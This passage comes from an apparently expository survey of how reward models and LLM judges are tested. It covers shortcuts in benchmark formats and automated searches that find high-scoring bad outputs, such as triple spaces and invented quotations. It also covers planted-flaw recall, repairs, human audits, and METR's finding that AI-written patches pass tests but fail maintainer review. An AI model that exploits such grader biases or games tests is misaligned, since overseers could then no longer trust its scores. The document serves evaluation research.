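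In RewardBench's mathematics items, every correct solution happened to put its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one put it under the heading "# Answer". A grader could therefore score 100% from the format alone. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the items to swap the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. In the worst case, at least 22% of the verdicts must have changed from right to wrong, although a grader that used only the format would have fallen to zero.

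In other items they added the comment "# bad" after each line of the correct program and "# good" after each line of the wrong one, which doesn't affect how either program runs. Across the ten reward models they tested, many of the rewrites pushed accuracy below chance. Among the seven that output a numerical score, the model with the best original accuracy was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 rewrites. Someone who used RewardBench to choose among these models might have picked the one that had best learned the test's quirks.

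Wu and colleagues acknowledge that another language model wrote the paraphrases and that they can't strictly guarantee the meaning stayed the same. The format swap is better evidence because it leaves the mathematics unchanged.

### Scores since then

The best reward models now do much better on RM-Bench. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models on 26 million comparisons selected through human checking and LLM judges. Their best model got 93.5% of the Hard pairs right. Smaller models in the series improved less.

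A high Hard score can also come from a bias in the opposite direction. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried a crude correction to the Skywork model that had led RM-Bench in 2024. They measured the average difference in its internal activity between formatted and plain answers, then subtracted that difference whenever the model scored an answer. The model's Hard score rose to 81.5%, but it now did badly whenever the correct answer was the formatted one.

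| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure polish tracker (theoretical) | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| The same model after the crude correction | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 | −60.7 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
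| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |

The last column roughly measures how much style affects a model's verdicts. The Normal column shows how well the model judges content when style doesn't help. The corrected model's Normal score of 54.0% shows that the correction removed most of its ability to recognize right answers. SOLAR had the best Hard score among the 20 leading models in 2024, but it did worse on Easy pairs, so it probably had a mild bias against elaborate answers.

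An outside test supports the recent improvement. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) fixed the analysis plan before scoring anything and measured 92.3% accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model across all RM-Bench pairs. Over several benchmarks, the model picked the longer answer in 48.1% of all pairs, but in only 8.2% of pairs where the shorter answer was correct. Its accuracy was lower, at 76.4%, on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with objectively correct answers. Nandakishore also found that always picking the longer answer scored below chance on every benchmark tested. The tests therefore slightly favor graders that prefer short answers.

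LLM judges that write out their reasons have generally scored lower. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to list the differences between two answers and mark each as material or immaterial. It scored 76.1% on RM-Bench. They report that this beats all open reward models, but their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2.

Many reward models in use score well below the best. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *BiasReducer* that five open reward models scored between 45% and 60% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs. They also built a newer test, Arena-StyleConflict, from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, using cases where the voter chose the less polished answer. The same five models scored between 20% and 51% on this test. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, the best of them on the Hard pairs, scored only 22.9%. Some of those votes were probably careless, and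 the more polished answer was better, so the models may not be quite as bad as these scores suggest.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the chance that a model has already trained on them. For most prompts, the model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Among the hardest items were those with exact instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B got 66.3% of these right, and most of the other leading models got less than 55%.

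### Objections to choosing items for their difficulty

If people keep only the items that a particular model gets wrong, the test is unfair to that model. Suppose models A and B each get 10% of ordinary items wrong, and their errors are independent. A test made only of items that A gets wrong gives A a score of zero and B a score of 90%, although the two are equally accurate on ordinary items.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues used 18 different models to filter test sets for difficult items. The ranking of the models they evaluated depended heavily on which model did the filtering. The filtering also favored items whose labels human annotators disagreed about, so a developer could mistake a disputed label for a fault in the grader.

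The usual reply is to design the items without looking at any model's errors. Wu and colleagues chose their rewrites this way, and Liu, Yao and colleagues applied the same nine pairings to every prompt. But such a test will miss some of a particular model's worst errors. Wu and colleagues expect rewrites aimed at one model to lower its accuracy even further.

Another objection is that failure rates on these tests do not estimate ordinary error rates. The 2024 Skywork model would score about 80% on a mixture of 60% Easy, 30% Normal and 10% Hard pairs, but about 59% with the Easy and Hard shares reversed. Either figure would reflect the model's accuracy in use only if the mixture matched the pairs it is given there. In *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Bowman and Dahl also argue that a test built from items that fool a model can leave out abilities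 the model already has, even when those abilities are essential to the task.

This objection is right, and people should not quote a Hard score as an error rate. But a developer about to train on a grader has a particular reason to care about rare errors, because training shifts the policy toward answers the grader overrates. An error that is rare in the test data may become common during training.

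A harder objection to answer is that writers find only the confusions they think of. In RM-Bench, Liu, Yao and colleagues tested length and Markdown. Sun and colleagues later lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0% by adding a few polite phrases to wrong answers, a weakness that RM-Bench's style pairings would not have revealed. Writing items while testing them on a live model helps somewhat, because people can follow up on whatever surprises them.

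There is also some evidence that different confusions have a common cause. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. On ordinary chat items, other kinds of rewrite then lowered accuracy by an average of 8.3 points instead of 15.9, even though the model had never trained on them. But this training might not reduce a confusion that nobody has thought of.

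### What a failure or a pass justifies

If the label is reliable and the two versions differ only as intended, a consistent failure shows that the rival attribute can outweigh the goal. This is good evidence against using the grader where that attribute varies. It does not show that the grader ignores the goal, since most verdicts in mathematics stayed the same when the format was swapped. After a failure, the developer should also reread the items, in case the rewrite changed more than the writer intended.

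Passing the test justifies a weaker conclusion than failing it. If a grader does well on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, the developer can conclude that this look-alike rarely changes the grader's verdicts at the strengths tested, but nothing about other look-alikes. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.5% on the Hard pairs, yet Fein and colleagues found that it and the four other models they tested tended to score wrong answers higher when those answers expressed no doubt.

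A judge can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both picked the answer that human experts preferred. o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini cited the answer's "Under 100 Characters" label and emoji in its favor. Across the experts' comparisons, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini gave the experts' reasons almost 50% less often. A judge's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, so this is weaker evidence than a test item with a false length label on an overlong advertisement would provide.

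A grader can rank every pair correctly and still be influenced by a rival attribute. Suppose it gives three points for correctness and two for polish. It would rank all four pairs in the planet example correctly, but if a policy already answers correctly, training on this grader would only make its answers more polished.

Malik and colleagues test for something similar with questions that have several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The invented grader would fail because its two correct answers score two points apart, while the lower of them scores only one point above the best wrong answer. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.2 out of 100 on these questions. The smallest model in the series scored 34.0, although it got 90.3% of RM-Bench's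 Easy pairs right.

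## Automated search for bad outputs that score well

A program can try thousands of outputs and keep the bad ones that score well, including some that people writing test items would not have thought of. This search is a small optimization against the proxy, run before the real one, so people can read the results before any policy learns from them.

Most searches repeat four steps, and each can go wrong.

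1. Propose an output, or a feature that outputs might have. A language model asked for suggestions may offer familiar ones, and it will struggle to guess a feature that appears in none of its examples.
2. Score the candidate with the proxy. For a feature, this means comparing versions of an answer with and without it. If the edit changes something else too, the feature may get the blame for an effect it did not cause.
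3. Check the candidate against an independent judge, usually another language model. A judge that shares the proxy's bias will hide the flaw, and one with a different bias may raise false alarms.
4. Refine the best candidates and repeat. Measurements are noisy, so picking the highest ones partly picks lucky ones, and the survivors need testing on fresh data.

### Triple spaces and invented quotations

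In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) ran this loop on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time and does well on RM-Bench. They chose 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models write user prompts for each. Six open models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.

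Another language model then read several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and suggested features that might explain the differences in score. Wang and colleagues did not tell it they were looking for reward-model biases, because it might have listed biases it had read about. They also reversed the scores, so it looked for features of apparently bad answers.

The search tested each feature by having a rewriting model add it to existing answers while changing as little else as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged each edited answer against the original. A feature counted as a bias if adding it raised the average reward but the judge preferred the edited version less than half the time. The search kept the most promising features and had a language model propose four variations of each.

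The strangest result came from questions about the assistant's political opinions. It developed like this:

| Feature added | Average change in reward | Judge prefers the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

This search began because one sampled answer happened to contain a typo. The first two features lowered the reward, so a search that dropped every unsuccessful candidate would never have reached the third.

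On fresh prompts, triple spaces raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on which of three models made the edits. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 1.2 points means a 77% chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer, but the judge preferred the spaced-out version only 2% of the time.

The effect varied greatly by topic. Triple spaces raised the score by 2.4 points when users wanted a conspiracy theory confirmed and lowered it by 3.7 points when they wanted a workplace email. The average effect across all 20 topics was only 0.07 points, so a search that pooled the prompts would probably have missed the bias.

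The search also found that the reward model gave higher scores to invented evidence. When users asked about events that never happened, adding a made-up quotation from an official or agency raised the reward by 1.1 to 1.3 points. The search had described only one case of a wider problem. Wang and colleagues broadened the description by hand to cover any plausible but false detail about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.5 points, although the judge preferred the result only 16% of the time.

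Invented quotations are probably the more dangerous of the two flaws in training, because reinforcement learning can reward a feature only if the policy produces it at least occasionally. Invented quotations appeared in 1.6% of the sampled answers, while triple spaces appeared in none.

### How much to trust the findings

Seventeen features, from seven of the 20 topics, reached a final test on unseen prompts, and ten passed. One feature that failed was ending an answer with "Hope this helps!", which raised the reward by about 0.9 points but did not affect the judge's assessment.

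Some of the ten are debatable. One was advising a user who believed a conspiracy theory to consider seeing a mental health professional if the topic distressed them. Claude preferred answers without this advice about 79% of the time, but some people would think the reward model was right to favor it. Wang and colleagues checked the list themselves but did not use a panel of human raters.

The statistical rule was also fairly lenient. It required a significant result with at least two of the three rewriting models, but it applied separately to the reward model and the judge, so the two rewriting models could differ. For two of the ten biases, only GPT-5 mini's edits clearly both raised the reward and made the answers worse according to the judge. One of these biases was encouraging a conspiracy believer to gather evidence. When Claude Haiku made the edits, the reward rose by 2.1 points, but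 the judge slightly preferred the edited answers. When Grok made them, the judge rated the edited answers worse, but the reward did not rise.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with a flat search, which proposes all its candidates at once and keeps the best. Each version tested 320 candidates per topic. Five rounds of refinement did best, then three rounds, then the flat search. They ran each version only once and got usable results on six topics, so they say a firm conclusion would need more runs.

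### Scoring every possible word

If the set of possible outputs is small enough, a program can score all of them. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. They had each of ten reward models score every token (a word or fragment of text) in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens.

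One model's highest-scoring words included "love" and "wonder," while another from the same developer gave its highest score to "freedom." Both gave some words for minority groups very low scores, alongside terms for violent crimes or fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear too often in the rejected answers used for training.

An independent check used a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The site's users ranked "Black people" around 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models' average ranking was 6,591st. The users were volunteers and may not be representative, but they would have to be very unusual to explain a gap that large.

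The reward models' rankings were closer to one another than to the human ranking. Ignoring ties, two reward models put just under 78% of item pairs in the same order on average, compared with just under 65% for a reward model and the human ranking.

An exhaustive search covers every answer in its range, but the range here is tiny because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens already allows about 66 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a method that repeatedly swaps tokens, guided by the reward model's gradients. With one of the models, the best single token had scored 4.6. The search found a three-token answer to the same question, the word "LIFE" with some formatting and a full stop, that scored 9.4.

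### Steering the text as it is written

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used the reward model to guide a language model as it wrote whole answers. To find bad answers that score well, they trained a language model on reversed preferences so that it tended to write bad answers. At each step, they took its five most likely next tokens and chose among them mainly by which gave the highest reward, with an adjustment meant to keep the text readable. To find good answers that score badly, they started from a normally trained model and chose tokens that lowered the reward.

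In one example, an answer about stealing personal data scored 6.0 when full of misspellings. The two original answers, which also helped with the theft, scored 3.4 and 2.8.

This method was better than random edits or edits based on a list of attributes at finding good answers with low scores. It was only about as successful as they were at finding bad answers with high scores, which a policy would learn to exploit. Allowing ten or more candidate tokens at each step produced more of these bad answers but made the text less readable. An unreadable answer that scores well is still evidence of a flaw in the proxy, though training may be less likely to produce such an answer.

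### Testing explanations and searching the data

A search can also start from pairs of answers that the reward model has already scored. In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads two answers and suggests why one scored higher. A second model then adds the suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall. He, Wu and colleagues trained the first model to prefer explanations that passed both tests.

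Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. Most suggestions from both failed, including many that must have sounded convincing. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about 25% would pass.

From 50 pairs of answers, He and colleagues identified six suspected biases in one reward model, including padding, polished language, repeating the user's details and adding precise statements of uncertainty. The last is a bias only if the precision is unjustified, as in their example, where the edited answer gives "roughly 80–90% confidence" without any basis. A careful forecaster who gave such a range would deserve a higher score.

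In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched the data instead of a reward model. A language model wrote each candidate feature as a one-line true-or-false program, such as one that checks whether an answer exceeds a certain length. They ran these programs on labeled examples to find features that predicted the label, then repeated the test on held-out examples.

On RewardBench 2, markdown headers helped predict the label in the factuality questions, as did a teacherly opening in the mathematics questions. Apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly in the safety questions, though refusing may be the right response to many of those prompts. For the questions with exact instructions, none of 95 candidate features survived testing. Those questions may have no such flaw, or they may have one that can't be written as a one-line program.

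Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on RewardBench 2, so these results show only that the shortcuts are available. Their experiments with text classifiers show that a model may not use every available shortcut. The researchers found ten features that predicted the labels in a set of sentence pairs, then edited the features out to see whether the classifiers' predictions changed. One classifier relied on nine of the features and another on only six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although that combination multiplied the odds of one label by about ten.

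### Planting flaws to see what a search misses

Researchers can directly estimate how many flaws a search misses by adding known flaws to the proxy, running the search and measuring the share of those flaws it finds, which is called recall. A list of confirmed flaws isn't enough for this estimate because the total number of flaws is unknown.

Suppose a search finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, a recall of 75%, and also finds nine natural ones. If natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 12 and the search missed about three. If the search is half as likely to find a natural flaw as a planted one, there are about 24 and it missed about 15.

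Wang and colleagues planted three features: section headers, lists, and openings such as "Sure." They added a fixed bonus to an ordinary reward model's score whenever an answer had the feature. For the judge, they used the same model with a penalty instead of the bonus. They also added random noise to both scores to imitate the effects of everything else in an answer.

The language model often suggested the right feature even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. Its success depended more on how common the feature was, and it did best when the sampled answers included a reasonable share with the feature and a reasonable share without it. The estimates are rough because each setting had only ten trials. Eight successes out of ten, for instance, would be compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%.

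The planted test covered only the initial suggestions, not the full search. Later rounds can find features that the sampled answers lack. Five of the 17 features in the final test, including triple spaces, appeared in none of the sampled answers. The full search may therefore be better at finding rare flaws than the initial suggestions were in the planted test.

For most natural flaws, though, planted ones probably make a search look better than it is:

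- A planted flaw has a short name, and a simple program can detect it. Some natural flaws would take a paragraph to describe.
- A fixed bonus has the same effect on every topic, unlike the reward for triple spaces.
- Random noise is unrelated to the planted feature. Natural flaws often occur together with real merits, as polish does with correctness, which makes them harder to separate.
- People tend to plant flaws they already know about, and the language model has probably read about the same ones.

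A harder test would be to alter some of the preference labels, train the reward model on them, and hide the change from whoever runs the search, though someone would still have to think of the flaw to introduce.

### Using the findings for repair

Once a search has found a flaw, developers can add examples of it to the training data with the correct labels. Pathmanathan and Huang searched for failures starting from 5% of their training pairs, added corrected versions and retrained the reward model from scratch. They then tested it on padded, misspelled, repetitive and oddly capitalized answers. In the version published in 2026, they report an average gain in robustness of 35% to 45%.

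Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. With 512 test pairs per dataset, drops of that size could be chance. Training the existing reward model further on only the corrected failures lowered accuracy much more, to 51.5% on the second dataset, which is barely better than guessing.

Once a reward model has trained on the bad outputs that a search found, those outputs are no longer an independent test of it. New examples of the same flaws are only slightly better, since they test whether the repair worked and not whether other flaws remain. Before the repair, developers should therefore set aside whole flaws, not just some examples of each. If a search finds 12 flaws, they could train on eight and keep every example of the other four for testing. The search may still miss some kinds of flaw, so flaws found by a different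 kind of search would be a stronger test.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) added about 1,000 bad answers with high scores to the training data, trained a new reward model and attacked it again. They stopped after two rounds, when their attack no longer worked. The new reward model had in effect been trained against that attack, so its resistance is weak evidence that it would resist other attacks.

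He and colleagues tested their repairs on separate benchmarks and included a useful control. They trained each reward model either on examples aimed at the suspected biases or on the same amount of ordinary preference data. Accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, changed as follows:

| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
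| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Targeted data did best each time, but ordinary data alone produced about 60% to 70% of the improvement. Without the ordinary-data control, the whole improvement would have looked like an effect of the search.

Removing one bias can also make a policy exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against the same Skywork reward model that Wang and colleagues searched, but subtracted points for longer answers. Answers became shorter as intended, but the policy became overconfident and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. When they trained it without the length penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed about the same.

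Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers cannot tell from scores on a fixed set of test answers whether a repair to a proxy fixed the problem or moved it elsewhere. Developers also need to optimize against the repaired proxy and measure several features of the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repair methods and found that none came with that evidence.

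## Held-out human judgment

In most of the automated searches, a language model decided which high-scoring answers were bad, and it may have shared some of the proxy's faults, so at some point people have to read the answers. Held-out human judgments are assessments that developers use only to check a proxy, not to build it. Developers show people a sample of answers, collect their verdicts and count how often the proxy agrees.

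### Designing the check

A sound check has six features.

1. Fresh items. The best sample is the untrained policy's own answers to prompts that nobody used in building the proxy, since training will start from answers like those.
2. New judges. People who labeled the training data would partly be comparing the proxy with their own earlier opinions. For *RubricsTree* (2026), a system for grading AI health advice, researchers measured agreement with six experts who were separate from the panel that had curated its criteria.
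3. Blinding. Judges should not see the proxy's score or know which system wrote an answer. In *NPCBench* (2026), a test of AI models on the treatment of a throat cancer, physicians gave 859 of 1,017 labels without knowing which model had written the answer.
4. Time and expertise. A hurried judge, or one who cannot check a claim, will tend to go by length and confidence, which are likely to be the proxy's faults too.
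5. A written definition of the construct. Judges need to know whether politeness counts, for example. A definition does not guarantee that they will apply it alike. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), experts shared a rubric that described every score level, yet they still used different assumptions and thresholds.
6. A pass mark fixed in advance, along with the rules for leaving items out. For *ConRub-Med* (2026), which tests a way of generating medical rubrics, researchers picked 24 questions at random before the experts started work. They could use only 17, but no exclusion depended on an expert's verdict.

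Developers also have to choose between checking a random sample to estimate how often the proxy is wrong and checking a targeted one to find more of its mistakes. The NPCBench physicians did one audit that concentrated on criteria where automated judges disagreed or patients' safety was at stake, and the researchers analyzed it separately from a broader audit.

### How many answers to check

Suppose the proxy picks the same answer as the judges in 300 of 400 pairs, or 75%. The uncertainty from sampling is

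standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) = 0.022

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, from 70.8% to 79.2%. Halving its width would take 1,600 pairs. If the developers had decided in advance that the whole interval must lie above 70%, this proxy would pass. With 75% agreement on only 200 pairs, the interval would start at 69% and the proxy would fail.

The interval describes the whole sample. If only 40 of the 400 pairs are about medicine, a figure of 75% on those 40 has an interval of about 13 points either way, so a serious fault in medical answers could go unnoticed.

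The formula also assumes the pairs are independent. If the 400 pairs come from 100 prompts with four pairs each, and results within a prompt correlate at 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9. The interval then widens to nearly 6 points either way. NPCBench's broader audit has more than 1,000 labels, but they all concern 54 answers to six patient cases, so they are weaker evidence about a seventh case than the same number of independent labels would be.

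Detecting rare faults requires the largest samples. If judges read 400 high-scoring answers and find none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 0.75%.

### When the judges disagree

Even a perfect proxy will disagree with judges when they make mistakes. The table assumes that each judge picks the better answer with a fixed probability and that judges' errors are independent.

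| Judge is right | Two judges agree | Perfect proxy agrees with one judge | Perfect proxy agrees with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% | 84.4% |
| 85% | 74.5% | 85% | 93.9% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 99.3% |

If two judges agree about 75% of the time, the highest score a proxy could be expected to get against one of them is about 85%. A proxy that scores 75% would then be right about 86% of the time. A developer can't interpret the proxy's score without knowing how often the judges agree, so at least two people should judge some of the items independently.

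A grader's agreement with human judges is weaker evidence of accuracy if the grader shares their errors. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, needed a grader for 41,180 combinations of summary and criterion, and its coders had no clinical training. The researchers used GPT-4.1 after checking it on 3,000 examples graded by physicians. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians at 0.707, while physicians agreed with one another at 0.681. If everyone's errors were independent, this would suggest that GPT-4.1 was more accurate than a typical physician. But GPT-4.1 may have learned what physicians usually say, including their common mistakes.

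### New judges with the old biases

Shared mistakes are the main weakness of this method. In an invented example, each pair has one confident answer and one tentative answer, and the confident one is correct 70% of the time. Raters choose the confident answer in 90% of pairs, whether or not it is correct. A reward model trained on their choices learns to choose the confident answer every time. The developer then recruits new raters from the same pool.

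| | Agrees with a new rater | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 90% | 70% |
| Another new rater | 82% | 66% |
| Perfect grader | 66% | 100% |

With a pass mark of 75%, the reward model passes and the perfect grader fails. The raters agree well with each other, so their agreement doesn't reveal the problem. Hiring more of them would only narrow the interval around a misleading estimate. On Campbell and Fiske's scale, agreement between two groups of raters from one pool is closer to reliability than to validity because the groups are so similar.

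Expertise may not remove such a bias. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to assess answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality. When lawyers compared two answers, they preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

The better answers also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues therefore rewrote the lower-quality answers to reverse the length difference, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of the resulting pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the original preference above chance was associated with length. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a better answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. A good legal answer may also need the extra words to cover unusual cases. Still, a reward model that favored length would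 agree with these lawyers more often than its ability to judge quality would justify.

Developers can reduce the problem by choosing judges who are likely to make different mistakes, or by giving them a different task. A judge who checks each claim against a source is less likely to be swayed by tone than one who picks the better answer. Pairs with known answers also help. In the invented example, testing the raters on a few dozen pairs where the tentative answer is correct would show that they got only 10% of them right.

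### Testing the judges themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings developers collect do not reflect preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. People also form opinions on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. A settled preference should stay much the same if someone repeats the question, rewords it or reorders the options, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for people who had given conflicting ratings.

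In PRISM, people score chatbot answers out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the lack of any real preference and another 14 to preferences formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These labels depend on the researchers' reading of each case.

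In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. Three pairs of prompts contained the same request in different words, and in 281 cases the same person rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of those cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Inconsistent raters can bias results in a way that doesn't average out over more people. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

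The consistent raters are not necessarily right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which might explain part of the 13-point difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits were weak predictors of who would be inconsistent, so developers cannot screen raters by those traits.

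Developers can test their judges' consistency by repeating some comparisons. In a check of 400 pairs, they could show 40 again in a later session with the answers in the opposite order, which adds only 10% more judgments. If judges often choose a different answer the second time, the proxy's agreement with them is weaker evidence that it measures the intended goal.

Consistency checks cannot detect a judge who consistently measures the wrong thing. One judge may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for such differences by interviewing judges about how they interpret the criteria and comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

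### Checking rubrics against experts

When the reward comes from a rubric, experts can check whether the LLM judge applies each criterion correctly and whether the criteria cover what matters. Researchers have checked the judge's accuracy much more than the rubric's coverage.

For *RAR^2* (2026), experts reviewed an LLM judge's decisions on PRBench, a set of rubrics for questions from professional work, with a third expert settling disagreements. The experts considered 12.6% to 14.6% of the criteria inapplicable to the answer being graded. A judge that can only pass or fail a criterion must still give a verdict on these, and that verdict goes into the reward. The RAR^2 method can drop criteria, and it dropped most of the ones the experts wanted dropped. The researchers counted a dropped criterion as agreement only if the experts had dropped it too, so the method could not raise its score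 by dropping criteria that were hard to judge.

RubricsTree replaced a general set of principles with specific yes-or-no criteria. Agreement with its six experts rose from 0.431 to 0.787 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Good agreement on every criterion doesn't help if no criterion covers the error that matters. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert one medical error into an answer and leave the rest unchanged, then scored both versions against the same rubric. The scores were often identical. In one example, a hundredfold dosing error did not visibly change the score. Rubrics worked best when a criterion named the affected fact, and worst on errors their writers could not have foreseen.

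To find out whether the inserted errors mattered, 12 clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 pairs of answers, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they said that the error would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 81 pairs (69.2%), which is close to the level expected by chance, since reviewers who said "yes" at random 80.3% of the time would agree on about 68% of pairs.

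The review therefore supports the claim that most of the errors were serious, but it is poor evidence of which ones were. Farrow and colleagues report that the disagreements were concentrated in four of the 13 types of error. A rubric that left out some of those may have been correct.

Yang and colleagues also had their lawyers score answers with rubrics written by legal experts. For each task, they ranked the three quality levels by average rubric score. The correlation between this ranking and the intended one averaged 0.150, compared with 0.908 when they ranked the levels by the lawyers' choices between pairs. An individual criterion gave both answers the same points in about three-quarters of the comparisons between quality levels.

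The rubrics may not have covered the qualities that Yang and colleagues varied, and length may have helped the pairwise choices. Rubrics also show why one answer scored higher, which a pairwise choice alone does not. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a rubric is valid because experts wrote it.

Choosing between two answers was also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for scoring one answer by rubric. The study took 242 hours of lawyers' time, which Yang and colleagues value at about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgment. At the median speed and the same average hourly rate, having three lawyers each judge 400 pairs would take about 38 hours and cost roughly $7,700. Slow cases would raise both figures, but few companies training a commercial model would find the cost prohibitive.

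### Code that passes tests but fails review

Software already has a demanding human standard, which is whether a project's maintainers would merge a change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared this standard with automated tests.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four came with inadequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and they did not review any human code for comparison.

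The follow-up, METR (2026), fixed both problems. METR recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues where a solution is judged by the tests written for the original human fix. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five AI models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

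The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 points lower in maintainer review than on the automated tests. Without it, the gap would have been 35 points, so nearly a third of the apparent gap came from maintainers being strict or inconsistent with all patches, including human ones.

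The 68% has its own sampling error, which METR's intervals leave out. With 47 patches, it could be off by about 13 points either way. Across that range, METR's averages still imply an adjusted gap of about 16 to 30 points.

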